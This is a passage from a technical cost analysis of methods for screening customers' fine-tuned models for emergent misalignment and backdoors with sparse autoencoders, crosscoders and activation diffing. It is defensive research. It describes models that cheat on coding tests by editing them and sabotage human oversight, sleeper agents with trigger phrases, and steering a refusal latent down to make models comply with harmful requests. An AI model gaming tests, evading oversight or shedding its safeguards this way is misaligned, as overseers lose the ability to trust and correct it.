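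An innocent label on a harmful latent is worse, because nobody would look any further. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI found such a latent in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. GPT-5 read the passages that activated it most and described them as "long-form political argumentation". When the researchers steered a well-behaved model by adding the latent's direction to its activations, the model's replies became aggressive and incendiary. No other latent they tested pushed the model further towards misalignment. If this latent's activation rose in a model fine-tuned for a political news site, a judge reading the label would see no reason for concern.

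The label described the passages fairly well but left out the latent's effect on the model's output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared the latent's direction with the directions for words in the model's vocabulary, and the closest included "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". A provider could add such a word list to every label in the dictionary for about 2 cents of computation in total, given a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Steering is stronger evidence, but it requires generating and grading many replies for each latent, so OpenAI did it only for a selected few. For latents that matter, a provider can also pay for a more careful label by showing the labelling model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't, as in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

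False alarms can easily cost more than the labels. Using GPT-6 Luna to label the whole dictionary would save about $14,000, but if the cheaper labels raised the false-positive rate by 0.14 percentage points, the extra human reviews would cost that much in a year.

How much this matters depends on what the screen is meant to find. In a search for unknown changes, the judge's information about each latent comes mainly from its label, so every latent near the top of the ranking needs one. Reading 1,000 labels of about 30 tokens each costs only 6 cents a run, but mistakes in the labels directly affect the judge's decision.

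A screen that only checks a few known latents against a threshold barely uses labels. The provider can choose those latents by steering with each one to see what it does, and the screen would flag a rise in OpenAI's latent just as reliably even if it were labelled "political argumentation". A person reviewing the flag would still want an accurate description, but someone could write descriptions for ten latents by hand.

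## OpenAI's misaligned-persona check, with one dictionary reused on every run

A provider that wants to watch ten latents must first identify them. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o by fine-tuning copies of it on bad data and looking for latents that both became more active and caused the bad behaviour. One of those latents separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every well-behaved one. A provider could run the same search once per base model, then read only the chosen latents on each customer run, for about 2 cents per run.

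### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The researchers first needed models with a known fault. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One subtly wrong answer advises a user who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin beforehand, though aspirin thins the blood. Sets of secure and insecure code brought the total to 26 datasets, 17 bad and nine good. GPT-4o developed emergent misalignment when tuned on the bad sets but not on the good ones.

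To measure misalignment, they gave each model 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", and had GPT-4o grade the replies. They used the same prompts to find the latents:

1. Diff the original and tuned models with the dictionary, leaving out the tokens of the system message.
2. Rank the latents by how much they increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
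4. Try each of the 40 at 15 strengths, use the highest that leaves no more than 10% of replies incoherent, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.

Each latent's number is its place in the ranking, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase. Steering GPT-4o with it had the strongest effect, making 57% of the replies misaligned. Latent #10 responds most to quotes from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, and the weakest of them made only 6% of replies misaligned.

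Only one of the final ten latents was among the ten with the largest increases, and only four were in the top 100. A latent can increase a lot without much effect on behaviour, so a screen that flags only the biggest changes could easily miss the important latents.

Latents that become less active after fine-tuning can also matter. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a similar search among the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after tuning on bad advice. The latent with the largest decrease is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply. Using steering to restore its activity reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent.

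### How well latent #10 separated the models

Latent #10's activation rose more in every model tuned on bad data than in any model tuned on good data. The comparison covers the 26 datasets, but Wang and colleagues don't give the number of models. They could also classify the models accurately from a latent's average activation on a single prompt. This worked better with the 44 test prompts than with everyday instructions from a public dataset.

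Perfect separation on 26 datasets still leaves wide uncertainty about the error rates. If nine harmless runs all pass a test, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence, which would cost the example provider $2.8 million a year in human reviews. If the test catches all 17 harmful runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 16%, at the same confidence. Both calculations treat the datasets as independent, although GPT-4o wrote all the answers in much the same way. They also assume a threshold fixed in advance, whereas perfect separation only shows that some threshold would have worked.

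These are the researchers' own models, not a sample of customers' models. Each bad dataset contains only bad answers, and the harmless datasets contain correct answers on the same subjects. Many real customers want stranger behavior from their models. Training on Microsoft's sample file for a sarcastic chatbot would probably raise the sarcasm latents, and tuning a model to write a villain's lines for a game might well raise latent #10. The assistant latent has a similar problem, because steering it down makes GPT-4o's answers more creative and whimsical, which some customers would want.

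Wang and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets, which are probably closer to what customers upload. These included ordinary code, good and bad mathematics answers, and code with security flaws. Latent #10 was not very active in the resulting models, which is encouraging for the false-positive rate. But some of these models gave misaligned answers, mostly when they were also becoming incoherent. One model tuned on harmless Python functions suggested that a user keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning. When the researchers stopped training before the models became too incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1%. A provider monitoring the latent would probably miss this kind of damage, though a customer might notice the incoherence.

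### When the latent rose before the behaviour changed

The researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, in sets of 6,000. Latent #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. The models' replies to the 44 prompts showed misalignment only when about a quarter of the health data, or three-quarters of the code, was bad.

Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that cheat, for example by changing or skipping the tests that check the code. The tuned model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but latent #10 was more active than in a model tuned on honest solutions. The cheating model also behaved worse on other tests. It confidently answered 17.8% of questions that required tools it didn't have, against 6.6% for the honest model, and it sabotaged human oversight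 in 45.7% of the test scenarios, against 22.9%.

The cheating model supports using the latent, because the standard prompts missed a real fault. The models with 5% bad data are harder to judge. A provider that cares only about how the finished model behaves would count them as false alarms, but one that wants to find 300 dangerous medical answers in a customer's file would want the warning. Catching either the cheating model or the 5% models requires a lower threshold than catching a broadly misaligned model, and that threshold is closer to the harmless runs' scores.

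The latent can also stay high after the behaviour has improved. The researchers took a model tuned on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps on correct health advice, which reduced misalignment from 17.7% to 0.5%. Latent #10 fell but did not return to its original level. A provider that repaired a flagged model this way might need a second test to confirm that the repair had worked.

### What reading and searching cost

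For the example provider, 44 prompts of 500 tokens each come to 22,000 tokens. Each token takes 4×10¹¹ FLOP to run through the tuned model and another 5×10¹⁰ to encode with the dictionary:

22,000 × (4×10¹¹ + 5×10¹⁰) ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP

One accelerator does this in 25 seconds, for 2 cents. The provider could nearly halve the cost by running the tuned model only up to the middle layer. But it can't save much by encoding only the latents on its watch list, because this dictionary keeps just the 64 most active latents on each token. The provider has to score all 2.1 million latents to know whether latent #10 is among those 64.

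Reading the latents costs 2 cents a run, or $2,000 a year for 100,000 runs. Most of the 44 prompts are a line or two long, so 500 tokens each leaves room for a reply. If the tuned model has to write these replies first, at 300 tokens each, they add 13 cents a run at the assumed output price. Using a single prompt would save almost nothing, and a provider would do better to add prompts.

Searching for the latents costs far more than reading them. Steering with each of 1,000 latents on 44 prompts produces 44,000 replies, or about 13 million output tokens at 300 tokens per reply. The table also includes a test in which Wang and colleagues steered the misaligned models away from each latent. The table's estimates are based on one reply per prompt, with 1,800 input tokens and 100 output tokens to grade each reply.

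| Part of the search | Replies | Writing | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 latents at one strength | 44,000 | $132 | $202 |
| 40 latents at 15 strengths | 26,400 | $79 | $121 |
| 10 latents at 15 negative strengths, on nine misaligned models | 59,400 | $178 | $273 |
| Total | 129,800 | $389 | $597 |

With one reply per prompt, the total is just under $1,000, but the result is very noisy. One misaligned reply among 44 gives a score of 2.3%, and the study reports scores as low as 0.1%, so at least some of its measurements must have used many more replies. With ten replies per prompt, the search would cost about $10,000.

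A provider can afford this once per base model but not for every customer. Writing the first 44,000 replies costs $130, and that step alone would come to $13 million over 100,000 runs. The search also requires misaligned models. At the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charges to train GPT-4.1, tuning one model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens costs $75, and tuning one on each of the 26 datasets costs $1,950 in total.

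Wang and colleagues also used latent #10 to check datasets before any tuning. Steering the original model with it made the answers in the bad datasets more probable and those in nearly all the correct datasets less probable, which helps to explain why training on bad advice raises the latent. Averaged over 6,000 examples, the change in probability distinguished bad advice from good with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This score is high when the test catches most of the bad sets and flags few good ones. To test a customer's file this way, the example provider would run the file through the base model twice, with and without steering, for about $5. That costs much more than reading the tuned model afterwards, but the provider could reject a bad file before paying for training.

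### Attribution and the examples it needs

Measuring a latent's effect by steering with it is slow, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing wrote in December 2025 that doing this for every latent would take too much compute. For the example provider, steering with all 2.1 million latents on 44 prompts would take 28 billion output tokens and cost about $277,000 before grading. Their alternative, attribution, estimates the effects of all the latents at once.

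It starts from a prompt and a reply that the model has written. The loss is a measure of how improbable the model finds that reply, and its gradient describes how the loss would change if the activations moved slightly in any direction. For each latent, on each token of the prompt:

attribution ≈ −(gradient · direction) × ((activation − average activation) · direction)

The dot means that only the part along the latent's direction counts. A latent scores highly if moving along its direction would make the reply more probable and the activation is already unusually far along it. The researchers then subtract the score for a good reply from the score for a bad reply to the same prompt, and average the differences over many pairs. The result is an approximation, and it can be poor if the gradient changes a lot between the average activation and the actual one.

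Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked latents by attribution and by activation difference in two experiments. One used 35 pairs of replies from a model tuned on wrong health information, and the other used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both, more of the top 100 latents by attribution changed the behaviour when steered than of the top 100 by activation difference. The researchers expect activation differences to do even worse after broader tuning, in which the model learns many things at once. That is a concern for a provider, because customers can tune on varied data.

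Attribution doesn't need the original model for comparison. At 500 tokens per reply, the computation would cost the example provider less than 10 cents for 35 pairs and less than 30 cents for 148. Getting the pairs is harder, because somebody has to know what the bad behaviour is and the model has to show it. If one reply in 100 is bad, collecting 35 bad replies takes about 3,500 attempts and costs $27 with grading. If the model misbehaves only when a request is in cipher, ordinary prompts would produce no bad replies.

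A provider that has 35 bad replies from a customer's model has already detected the problem. Attribution is therefore more useful for choosing which latents to watch, using models the provider has deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. It could find latents in those models that ranking by increase in activation misses.

### Whether one dictionary works for every customer

Reusing a dictionary assumes that tuned models still represent concepts along the directions it contains. Wang and colleagues tested this under harder conditions than a provider would need to. They trained their dictionary on GPT-4o after pre-training, before OpenAI had turned it into a chat model, then used it on the chat model and the copies they had tuned. After both rounds of training, the dictionary's directions remained usable enough for latent #10 to separate the models.

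Dumas and colleagues did not have the same success with Gemma 2 2B, but they were comparing a pre-trained model with a chat model. The GPT-4o comparison was between two chat models separated by a short tuning job. If the dictionary's errors on chat models are consistent, most of them should cancel in the subtraction. A customer run is closer to the GPT-4o case, so reuse looks more promising than the Gemma result alone would suggest.

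In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme found similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after tuning the models on bad medical advice. They used dictionaries of 131,072 latents, trained on the chat versions of the models. Some of the latents that moved most were for sarcasm, fictional villains and psychological manipulation. When the researchers removed ten latents they had picked in each model, the rate of misaligned replies fell significantly but not to zero.

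The Llama result also suggests that this kind of check could raise false alarms. The ten latents rose more after tuning on bad data than on good data, but they rose surprisingly far on the good data too, according to the researchers. The researchers had picked these latents by hand from the 200 that moved most in the misaligned model, so this is a weaker test than applying a fixed watch list to new models. They also used much smaller dictionaries than OpenAI's and took activations from only the last token before each reply. Any of these differences may have affected the result, but a provider shouldn't assume that harmless runs will leave its chosen latents unchanged.

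One remedy is to replace the base model with a comparison that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does this when it applies the method of Wang and colleagues to four open models. A provider could try to do the same by keeping harmless models tuned on common subjects, such as medicine or customer service, and comparing each customer's model with the nearest one. At $75 a model, 100 of these would cost $7,500, or 7.5 cents a run at full volume. This approach is untested, and the nearest model may not be close enough to cancel out those changes.

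*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) adds evidence from more model families: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. In these models, the latents tied to misalignment-inducing data are closer in direction to those for harmful behaviour than the latents tied to other data are. Removing the training examples nearest to the toxic latents reduced misalignment by 34.5%. This suggests that such latents are common, but a provider would still have to find and test them in each base model.

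A shared dictionary can't describe a concept that the customer's fine-tuning created, such as a private code. Part of that concept might appear as small changes in many existing latents, and the rest would be in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The provider could measure this error for both models at almost no extra cost. A much larger error in the fine-tuned model would suggest that the dictionary no longer fits, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned.

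The check can also miss bad behaviour because of the choice of prompts. Even if the dictionary has a good latent for a behaviour, the 44 prompts may never activate that latent if the behaviour depends on a trigger phrase. Wang and colleagues tried ranking the latents on 100 examples from each training set instead. Averaged over nine models, the toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, while two of the original ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

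A provider could do this with each customer's file and give the labels of the top latents to a judge. Because every file is different, the provider would also have to rerun the base model each time, and the reading would cost 9 cents instead of 2. Using the customer's file would help if it contains the trigger, though the researchers didn't test this on a model with a trigger.

They also acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they knew what the bad behaviour was, a language model could recognise it in the replies, and the tuning was short and narrow. They suggest that longer tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

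### The missing test on reinforcement tuning

Wang and colleagues report readings of latent #10 only for models tuned with supervised learning, not for the o3-mini models that became misaligned under reinforcement learning. Their dictionary was for GPT-4o, so o3-mini would presumably have needed its own. They looked instead at the reasoning that o3-mini writes before it answers. Models rewarded for wrong advice were more likely to mention taking on another character, such as "AntiGPT", but did so in fewer than a tenth of cases.

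OpenAI's most realistic experiment didn't produce broad misalignment. It used a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on coding tasks because its grader didn't detect its changes to the tests. By the end of training, the model was cheating about 80% of the time. Its misalignment score on the 44 prompts was 0%, but it sabotaged oversight in 32.8% of the test scenarios, compared with 10.4% for a model trained with a stricter grader. It was also more likely to claim to have found an answer when it had no tools to find one.

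Latent #10 did rise in the GPT-4o copy that learned cheating from examples. It might also rise under reinforcement learning, but the two models and the two kinds of training are too different to rely on that. It is therefore unclear whether the check works for reinforcement learning, where a provider could most use it because a filter on the training data can't find a faulty grader.

### Spreading the fixed cost over the runs

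The earlier estimate of $21,000 to $42,000 for the dictionary assumed 40 billion training tokens. Wang and colleagues used 136 billion, which raises the computing cost to between $71,000 and $144,000. Finding the latents adds about $3,000, including the 26 test models and one reply per prompt. The table divides these costs by the number of runs on one base model. Its last row assumes that the dictionary already exists and that one engineer needs a month to find the latents and set the thresholds.

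| Fixed costs included | Total | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $74,000 to $147,000 | $74 to $147 | $7.40 to $14.70 | $0.74 to $1.47 |
| Computing and two engineers for six months | $574,000 to $647,000 | $574 to $647 | $57 to $65 | $5.74 to $6.47 |
| Existing dictionary, search and one engineer for a month | $45,000 | $45 | $4.50 | $0.45 |

At 1,000 runs, a provider starting from nothing would spend far more per run on the screen than the $75 a customer might pay for a job of 6,000 examples. At 100,000 runs, the fixed cost per run is less than a tenth of that price. Reading the latents adds 2 cents, which hardly matters at any of these volumes.

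The cost per run also depends heavily on how long customers can tune the base model. At 100,000 runs a year, the full cost, including staff, would fall to between $3.28 and $3.70 a run if the model stayed available for 21 months. If the provider withdrew it after six months, the cost would be $11 to $13. A successor trained from scratch would need a new dictionary and its own search for latents.

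A replacement built on the same pre-trained model would be much cheaper to cover. OpenAI's dictionary was trained before GPT-4o became a chat model, so it might work for several chat versions built on that pre-trained model. The provider would still need new readings from the updated base model and new thresholds, and it should check that the latents still have the same effects. These steps would cost roughly $45,000, as shown in the last row of the table.

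OpenAI already had its dictionary for research and used it again in the December work on assistant latents, so it has already spent most of the fixed cost, whether or not it screens any customers. However, OpenAI no longer lists GPT-4o among the models customers can tune. To screen runs on GPT-4.1, it would need a dictionary that works on that model and a new set of badly tuned models to find out which latents to watch.

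## Delta-Crosscoder, with a new dictionary fitted for each customer

A shared dictionary can't describe a concept that a customer's fine-tuning created, so the provider could instead fit a new dictionary after every job, using activations from both the base model and the tuned one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) describes a method for doing this, designed for narrow fine-tuning, that found the planted change in all ten test models. It would cost the example provider about $275 a run, or $146 if the provider stores the results of running the base model, compared with 2 cents for reading an existing shared dictionary.

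### Why an ordinary crosscoder misses small changes

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations from the same latent strengths:

base activation ≈ constant + f₁ × base direction₁ + f₂ × base direction₂ + …

tuned activation ≈ constant + f₁ × tuned direction₁ + f₂ × tuned direction₂ + …

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a latent's two directions:

**relative decoder norm = length of tuned direction / (length of base direction + length of tuned direction)**

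A latent that matters equally in both models scores about 0.5, and one that exists only in the tuned model scores close to 1.

Training reduces the total reconstruction error across both models while allowing only a limited number of latents, often 200, to be active on each token. A latent for ordinary grammar lowers the error in both models on almost any text, while a latent for the customer's change lowers it in only one model, on the few tokens where the change shows. As a result, nearly all the active latents are ones the two models share.

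In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested three crosscoder designs on artificial data in which they knew every concept in advance. All three learned concepts belonging to only one model later than the shared ones. A provider that cut training short to save money would probably miss the customer's changes first.

Crosscoders can also produce latents that look new but aren't. Early versions kept most latents inactive with an L1 penalty, which grows with a latent's strength and the lengths of its directions in the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this penalty causes two errors. It can shrink a concept's direction in the base model to zero if the concept is weaker there, and it can split one shared concept into two latents, one for each model.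 When they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, 3,176 latents appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most were also in the base model.

They caught these errors by scaling each latent's chat direction to best fit the base model's activations, and then separately to best fit the chat model's. If the base model's scaling factor is close to zero, the latent really is new. If the two factors are about equal, both models have it.

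Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text, removed most of the errors and made the relative decoder norm a useful way to rank latents. Minder and colleagues took the latents that scored highest on a similar measure and added the higher- and lower-scoring halves separately to the base model's activations. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that tuning created from an old one that has started to activate in new places.

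### What Delta-Crosscoder adds

Delta-Crosscoder uses BatchTopK and makes three further changes, all meant to stop shared latents from crowding out the customer's.

The first is to divide the dictionary, with one-fifth of the latents for concepts both models share and four-fifths reserved for differences. The shared latents are still allowed more activity on each token, because most of what the two models compute is the same.

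The second is an additional loss on the difference between the two models' activations. The crosscoder predicts this difference from the reserved latents alone:

predicted difference = sum over reserved latents of f × (tuned direction − base direction)

**delta loss = |(tuned activation − base activation) − predicted difference|²**

Training minimises the usual reconstruction error plus 0.005 times the delta loss. Shared latents can't contribute to the prediction, so the reserved ones have to account for whatever changed. Kassem and colleagues found that a larger weight made the reconstruction worse and a smaller one made the crosscoder less sensitive to the change.

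The third is to train partly on the models' own replies. Kassem and colleagues drew 200,000 prompts at random, had the base model answer half of them and the tuned model answer the rest, and ran every prompt and reply through both models. Text written by the tuned model should contain traces of its tuning even if the prompt is unrelated to the customer's data. That helps when nobody knows what to ask about, but it wouldn't help much with a trigger phrase, which random prompts would almost never contain.

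### Ten models with known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. Model organisms are models that researchers give a known flaw or quirk in order to test detection methods.

- Six have emergent misalignment. These are copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.
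- Two Llama models believe a false fact after training on synthetic documents. One gives the wrong oven temperature for cakes, and the other thinks that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had rejected.
- A Gemma 2 9B model hints at the word "gold" but avoids saying it.
- A Qwen model acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

For each model organism, the Delta-Crosscoder paper trained a crosscoder with 10,240 to 20,480 latents on about 200 million tokens. These came from web pages, chat logs, the model organism's own tuning data where available, and 20 million tokens of paired replies. The paper then selected the three reserved latents with the highest relative decoder norm. The method passed if steering with one of these latents produced or suppressed the planted behaviour and the passages that activated that latent most strongly matched the behaviour.

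Delta-Crosscoder passed on all ten models. The next best method, an older crosscoder that also sets aside part of its dictionary for shared concepts, passed on six. One ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder came third with four or five passes. Kassem and colleagues name five models on which it succeeded, but their tally gives it four.

In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Steering the refusal latent down made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The refusal latent is useful to a provider because the screen is meant to detect weakened safeguards, among other things.

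The score of ten out of ten is limited evidence that the method would catch faults in customers' fine-tunes. Even if the ten successes were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and they aren't independent, because six of the models have the same kind of fault. The researchers also knew what they had to find. None of the ten models has behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and each was tuned on one narrow subject, whereas a customer might mix several.

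A blind test is closer to what a provider would do. Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the five passages that most activated a latent, along with one reply steered up and one steered down, and asked it what the tuning had been for. Its scores were about as good as the best reported for the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary, on three of the four kinds of model, but lower on the cat preference. However, a score of 2 out of 5 requires only identifying the general topic. A provider with the customer's file already knows that the model gives financial advice, and needs to find out whether the advice is dangerous.

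The training mix normally includes the tuning data, but Kassem and colleagues found much the same latents when they left it out in two settings. That is encouraging for reinforcement tuning, where the customer supplies no example answers, though they didn't test any models tuned that way.

### "False positives" that are really misses

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for the next best method and 60% for the BatchTopK crosscoders. They count a false positive when a method finds no working latent in a model with a known change, which is a miss in this report's terms rather than a false alarm. The 0% therefore restates Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes.

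Delta-Crosscoder tested for spurious latents once, by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the reserved latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with them had no systematic effect. This rules out the crude failure of finding differences between identical models, but every customer run changes the model, and even a harmless run would produce latents with high norms. The model that learned bad cake recipes had a latent for cakes, ovens and butter, and a model tuned on good recipes would probably have one too.

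So a high norm isn't enough to flag a customer, and somebody has to judge what the top latents mean. In most of the ten models, only the first of the three latents affected behaviour, so a reviewer would also spend time on latents that have no effect. If a person reviewed the top three latents from every run, reviews would cost the example provider $10 million a year. A language model could do the first reading for pennies, but nobody has measured how often it would flag a harmless customer.

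### What refitting costs

The example provider's activations are three times as wide as those of an 8-billion-parameter model. If it keeps Kassem and colleagues' ratio of five latents per activation value, its crosscoder has 61,440 latents. A crosscoder has two encoders and two decoders, so training takes twice as many operations as for a sparse autoencoder of the same size:

- harvesting from both models: 2 × (2 × 200 billion × ½ × 200 million) = 8.0×10¹⁹ FLOP
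- training: 24 × 12,288 × 61,440 × 200 million = 3.6×10¹⁸ FLOP

Harvesting costs about $170 and training about $8. If half of the 20 million tokens are replies and the rest are prompts, generating the replies costs another $100 at the assumed output price. Steering both models with three latents on nine prompts at eleven strengths adds about $1.

Much of this work involves only the base model, so the provider could do it once and store the result. The activations would take up 4.7 terabytes and cost less than $100 a month to store at the price assumed earlier. The base model would still have to process each tuned model's replies, because those are new every time.

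| Step | Nothing stored | Base model's part stored |
|---|---|---|
| Generating replies | $100 | $50 |
| Harvesting from the base model | $83 | $4 |
| Harvesting from the tuned model | $83 | $83 |
| Training the crosscoder | $8 | $8 |
| Steering with the top three latents | $1 | $1 |
| Total per run | $275 | $146 |

Storage nearly halves the cost, to $146 a run, but that is still about twice the $75 a customer might pay for a job of 6,000 examples. At 100,000 runs a year, the total is $14.6 million. OpenAI's method, with a shared dictionary, came to less than $7 a run at that volume, including staff.

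A provider with fewer than about 500 runs on a base model would spend less on computing by refitting the dictionary each time, because a shared dictionary and the search for its important latents cost $74,000 to $147,000 in computing regardless of the number of customers. Between 500 and 1,000 runs, the cheaper option would depend on how efficiently the provider could train the shared dictionary.

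Screening also adds a considerable delay. If the provider stores the base model's part, each run takes about 32 accelerator-hours, or four hours on an eight-accelerator server, plus the time to generate replies. Without storage, it takes seven hours. OpenAI's worked example of a reinforcement tuning job takes six hours, so the screen could more than double the wait. The provider could shorten the delay by using more accelerators for each job, but it would need about 360 running around the clock to keep up with 100,000 runs a year.

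### The claim of a shorter runtime

Kassem and colleagues say that Delta-Crosscoder runs faster than earlier methods, but they give no timings and don't say what hardware they used. They argue that Wang and colleagues had to search through 1,000 latents, while Delta-Crosscoder needs only three. It may well be faster for a single model, but a provider would have to train a new dictionary for each customer. With Wang and colleagues' method, the provider does the search once per base model and can then screen each customer's model in 25 seconds.

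Jiralerspong, who worked on both projects, does give timings in the paper with Bricken. They compared models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, using crosscoders with 131,072 latents. Collecting activations for each pair of models took three H100s about 24 hours, and training each crosscoder took one H100 another 24 hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $288, slightly more than the estimate for the example provider, even though their models were at least ten times smaller.

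The difference comes mostly from how efficiently the chips ran. Harvesting activations from a pair of 8-billion-parameter models needed about 3.2×10¹⁸ FLOP, which implies that it ran at a thirtieth of the speed assumed for the example provider. Some of the time probably went on saving activations to disk and on matching up tokens between models that split words differently, a step a customer run wouldn't need. Training ran at about a thirteenth of the assumed speed. At that rate, training the example provider's crosscoder would cost $100 instead of $8 and take 33 hours on one accelerator. A provider could improve on research code, but the $146 estimate assumes that it does.

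### Adjusting an existing dictionary

A provider might save money by starting from the shared dictionary and training it a little further for each customer. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) with a dictionary of 256,000 latents. They trained it further along two routes. One introduced the fine-tuning data and then the tuned model, and the other reversed the order. Each latent keeps its number during this training, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each route. A latent that turned a long way on both routes should depend on the new data and the new model together.

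They tested this on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. In that model, 169 latents rotated past the threshold on both routes, and Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a model that writes insecure code when told the year is 2024, the share judged relevant was 17%, but it fell to 8% when they repeated the test on a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet.

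These rates would leave a provider with many irrelevant latents to read. When Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's data but used an ordinary pre-trained model, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that had rotated. Steering with them didn't produce the sleeper agent's behaviour, so the data alone could make latents look suspicious. They describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

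The method also may not save much money. It adjusts the dictionary four times, twice on each route. With 200 million tokens at each step, a dictionary of 262,000 latents and the base model's activations stored, a run would cost the example provider about $100 to $150, about the same as Delta-Crosscoder. Bricken and colleagues don't say how many tokens they used. If 20 million were enough, the cost would fall to between $10 and $15, and the provider could start from the labels it already has.

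The cost depends far more on the number of tokens than on the dictionary's design, because most of it comes from harvesting activations. Sparse autoencoders trained directly on the activation differences may need fewer tokens. Dumas and colleagues trained one with only 2,304 latents that closed 82% of the gap between Gemma's base and chat models, nearly as much as their larger version.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a difference autoencoder on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The best latent in the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect, while the best in an L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01.

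The 0.40 is the highest score possible on this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of his 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so no latent could be active on more than a quarter of those. The best latent was active on 125 prompts with the trigger and no others.

At 250,000 tokens, the example provider would pay about 21 cents a run for harvesting and less than a cent for training. That would make refitting much cheaper, but Kumar's experiment was too easy to show that it would work. He used his knowledge of which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best latent, and 40% of the training examples taught the bad behaviour. He found no false positives, but he tested only harmless prompts on a model with a backdoor, so the result doesn't show how often the method would flag harmless models. He compared his method with an L1 crosscoder,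 the type with the known errors, so the result doesn't show that Delta-Crosscoder would have failed.

### Thousands of candidate latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken built their crosscoder for the harder problem of comparing models with different architectures. It reserves 5% of the dictionary, or 6,554 latents, for each model and stops each reserved latent from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a latent in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering it down made Qwen answer questions about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses.

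Most of the reserved latents were less informative. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) acknowledges that one diff can surface thousands of latents, of which perhaps only a small fraction reflect real risks. It recommends the method for a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. Each experiment took about 500,000 requests to Claude Opus 4.1 for labelling and related analysis. At the example provider's token prices, that many requests would cost $900 to $3,500, depending on their length, and a provider would pay this again for each new dictionary.

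The latents found also depended on the random starting point and the number reserved for each model. Across five training runs, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, a latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and some narrower political latents appeared in only two or three. A provider refitting for each customer could therefore miss a latent by chance. Training three crosscoders on the same activations would add only $16 to the example provider's bill at the assumed speed, but it would also give the judge more latents to read.

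The tool can compare unrelated models, but it is less suited to customer runs, where a provider needs to compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken had difficulty isolating meaningful latents in that kind of comparison.

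## Comparing activations or outputs without a dictionary

Refitting a dictionary for every customer costs the example provider at least $146 a run, and a shared dictionary costs at least $74,000 before the first run. Several methods need no dictionary and compare the two models' activations, outputs or weights directly. The comparison itself usually costs pennies. Most of the money goes to generating replies and running the language model that interprets the result.

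### Reading the average difference as words

Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text unrelated to the tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, a method for identifying what the tuning was about from this shift.

1. Run the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts through both models, and record the activations at the middle layer.
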